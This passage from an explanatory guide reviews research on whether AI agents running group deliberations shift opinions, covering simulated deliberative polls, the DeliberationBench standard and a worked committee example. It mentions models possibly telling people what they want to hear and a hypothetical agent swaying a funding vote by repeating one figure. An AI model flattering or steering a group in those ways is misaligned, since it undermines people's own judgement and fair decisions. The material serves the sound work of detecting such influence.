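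A harder test used a real case, South Korea's 2017 deliberative poll on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. In a deliberative poll, a sample of citizens give their opinions, study balanced information, discuss it in small groups and give their opinions again. Among participants who took a side, support for resuming construction was 57.0% at first, 59.3% after the study materials and 59.2% after the discussions. Jang and colleagues used real participants' records to build 498 agents for each of six models. The agents' initial support ranged from 29% to 89% depending on the model, but after the simulated debates, most agents favored halting construction under all six models. The simulation was simpler than the real sessions, which lasted three days and included experts, but a policymaker who relied on it would have predicted the wrong result.

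Shao and colleagues simulated the facilitator effect that Ruth wants to measure. They rebuilt the city experiment, in which Alsobay and colleagues found that an AI facilitator brought 2.9 more facts into the discussion. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 playing all five members, the facilitator added 1.02 facts. It added 1.39 with a Qwen model and reduced the number by 1.79 with a Mistral model. One reason for the small effect with Sonnet is that its groups mentioned 27 of the 30 facts without a facilitator, just as a simulated Tomas would probably mention the builder early on without being prompted.

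A simulation that matches a human result may still prove little. Shao and colleagues re-examined GPT-4's predictions for 70 survey experiments and found that 58 matched the human effect within a set margin. In 42 of those 58, the human effect was so close to zero that always predicting no effect would also have matched. If an agent's steering has only a small effect, a simulation that can't detect steering at all may look accurate.

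Jang and colleagues suggest using simulated deliberation to bring out arguments, though they had no data to test that use. Ruth could rehearse with a simulation to see whether her agent breaks its assignment, or whether somebody raises an objection the committee hasn't considered. She shouldn't use it to estimate how many dollars the agent would move.

### Human deliberation as a standard for influence

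If Ruth finds that the agent moved money, she still has to decide whether that was harmful, because an agent that gets Tomas to mention the builder also changes the division. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes judging an AI's influence by comparing it with the effects of deliberative polls. This is appealing because people can accept the polls' procedure as fair without first agreeing on which opinions are right.

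The researchers took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as taxes, voting, energy and chatbots. In their own experiment, 4,088 Americans rated proposals on one of 12 topics from 0 to 10, chatted with one of six models, and rated the proposals again. Three quarters of the participants discussed the topic with the model, and the rest talked about travel.

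Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain it after conversations about the topic. The pattern was statistically significant for both the political questions (p = 0.02) and those about chatbots (p = 0.01), but did not appear among people who talked about travel. The six models had similar effects on opinion even though people rated some conversations as much more accurate and enjoyable than others, so here too ratings were a poor guide to influence.

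The spread of opinion (standard deviation) fell by 0.13 points in the polls but rose by about 0.1 after the chats. The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls and did not change significantly after the chats. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but did not test this. The increase in spread was also not significantly larger than among the people who talked about travel (p = 0.07), so the chats may not have caused it.

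Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge limits to their standard. All the data come from the United States, and its idea of desirable influence comes from Western liberal democracy. The choice of briefing materials for each poll can introduce bias. Polls also go out of date, which is why the researchers left out immigration. A model might depart from a poll's result because it gave people better information, so a difference is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove manipulation. They also advise against training models to match the polls, since a model could produce the same shift in opinion by quite different means.

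The benchmark has two more limitations when applied to meetings. Its conversations were one-to-one, so it doesn't measure the influence of an agent that decides whom to call on or when to sum up. It also measures a pattern across many proposals, and a model could follow the polls on most of them while pushing people the wrong way on one, which may be the only decision that matters to a committee.

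Ruth can apply the idea behind deliberative polls to the three private divisions. If $6,000 moves to the roof between the first and second, after Tomas has told the others about the builder, the members have probably responded to a reason. If $10,000 moves to the youth club between the second and third, when nobody has offered a new fact or argument and the agent has mentioned Lena's figure four times, Ruth should ask the others why they changed their minds before the committee pays out the money.
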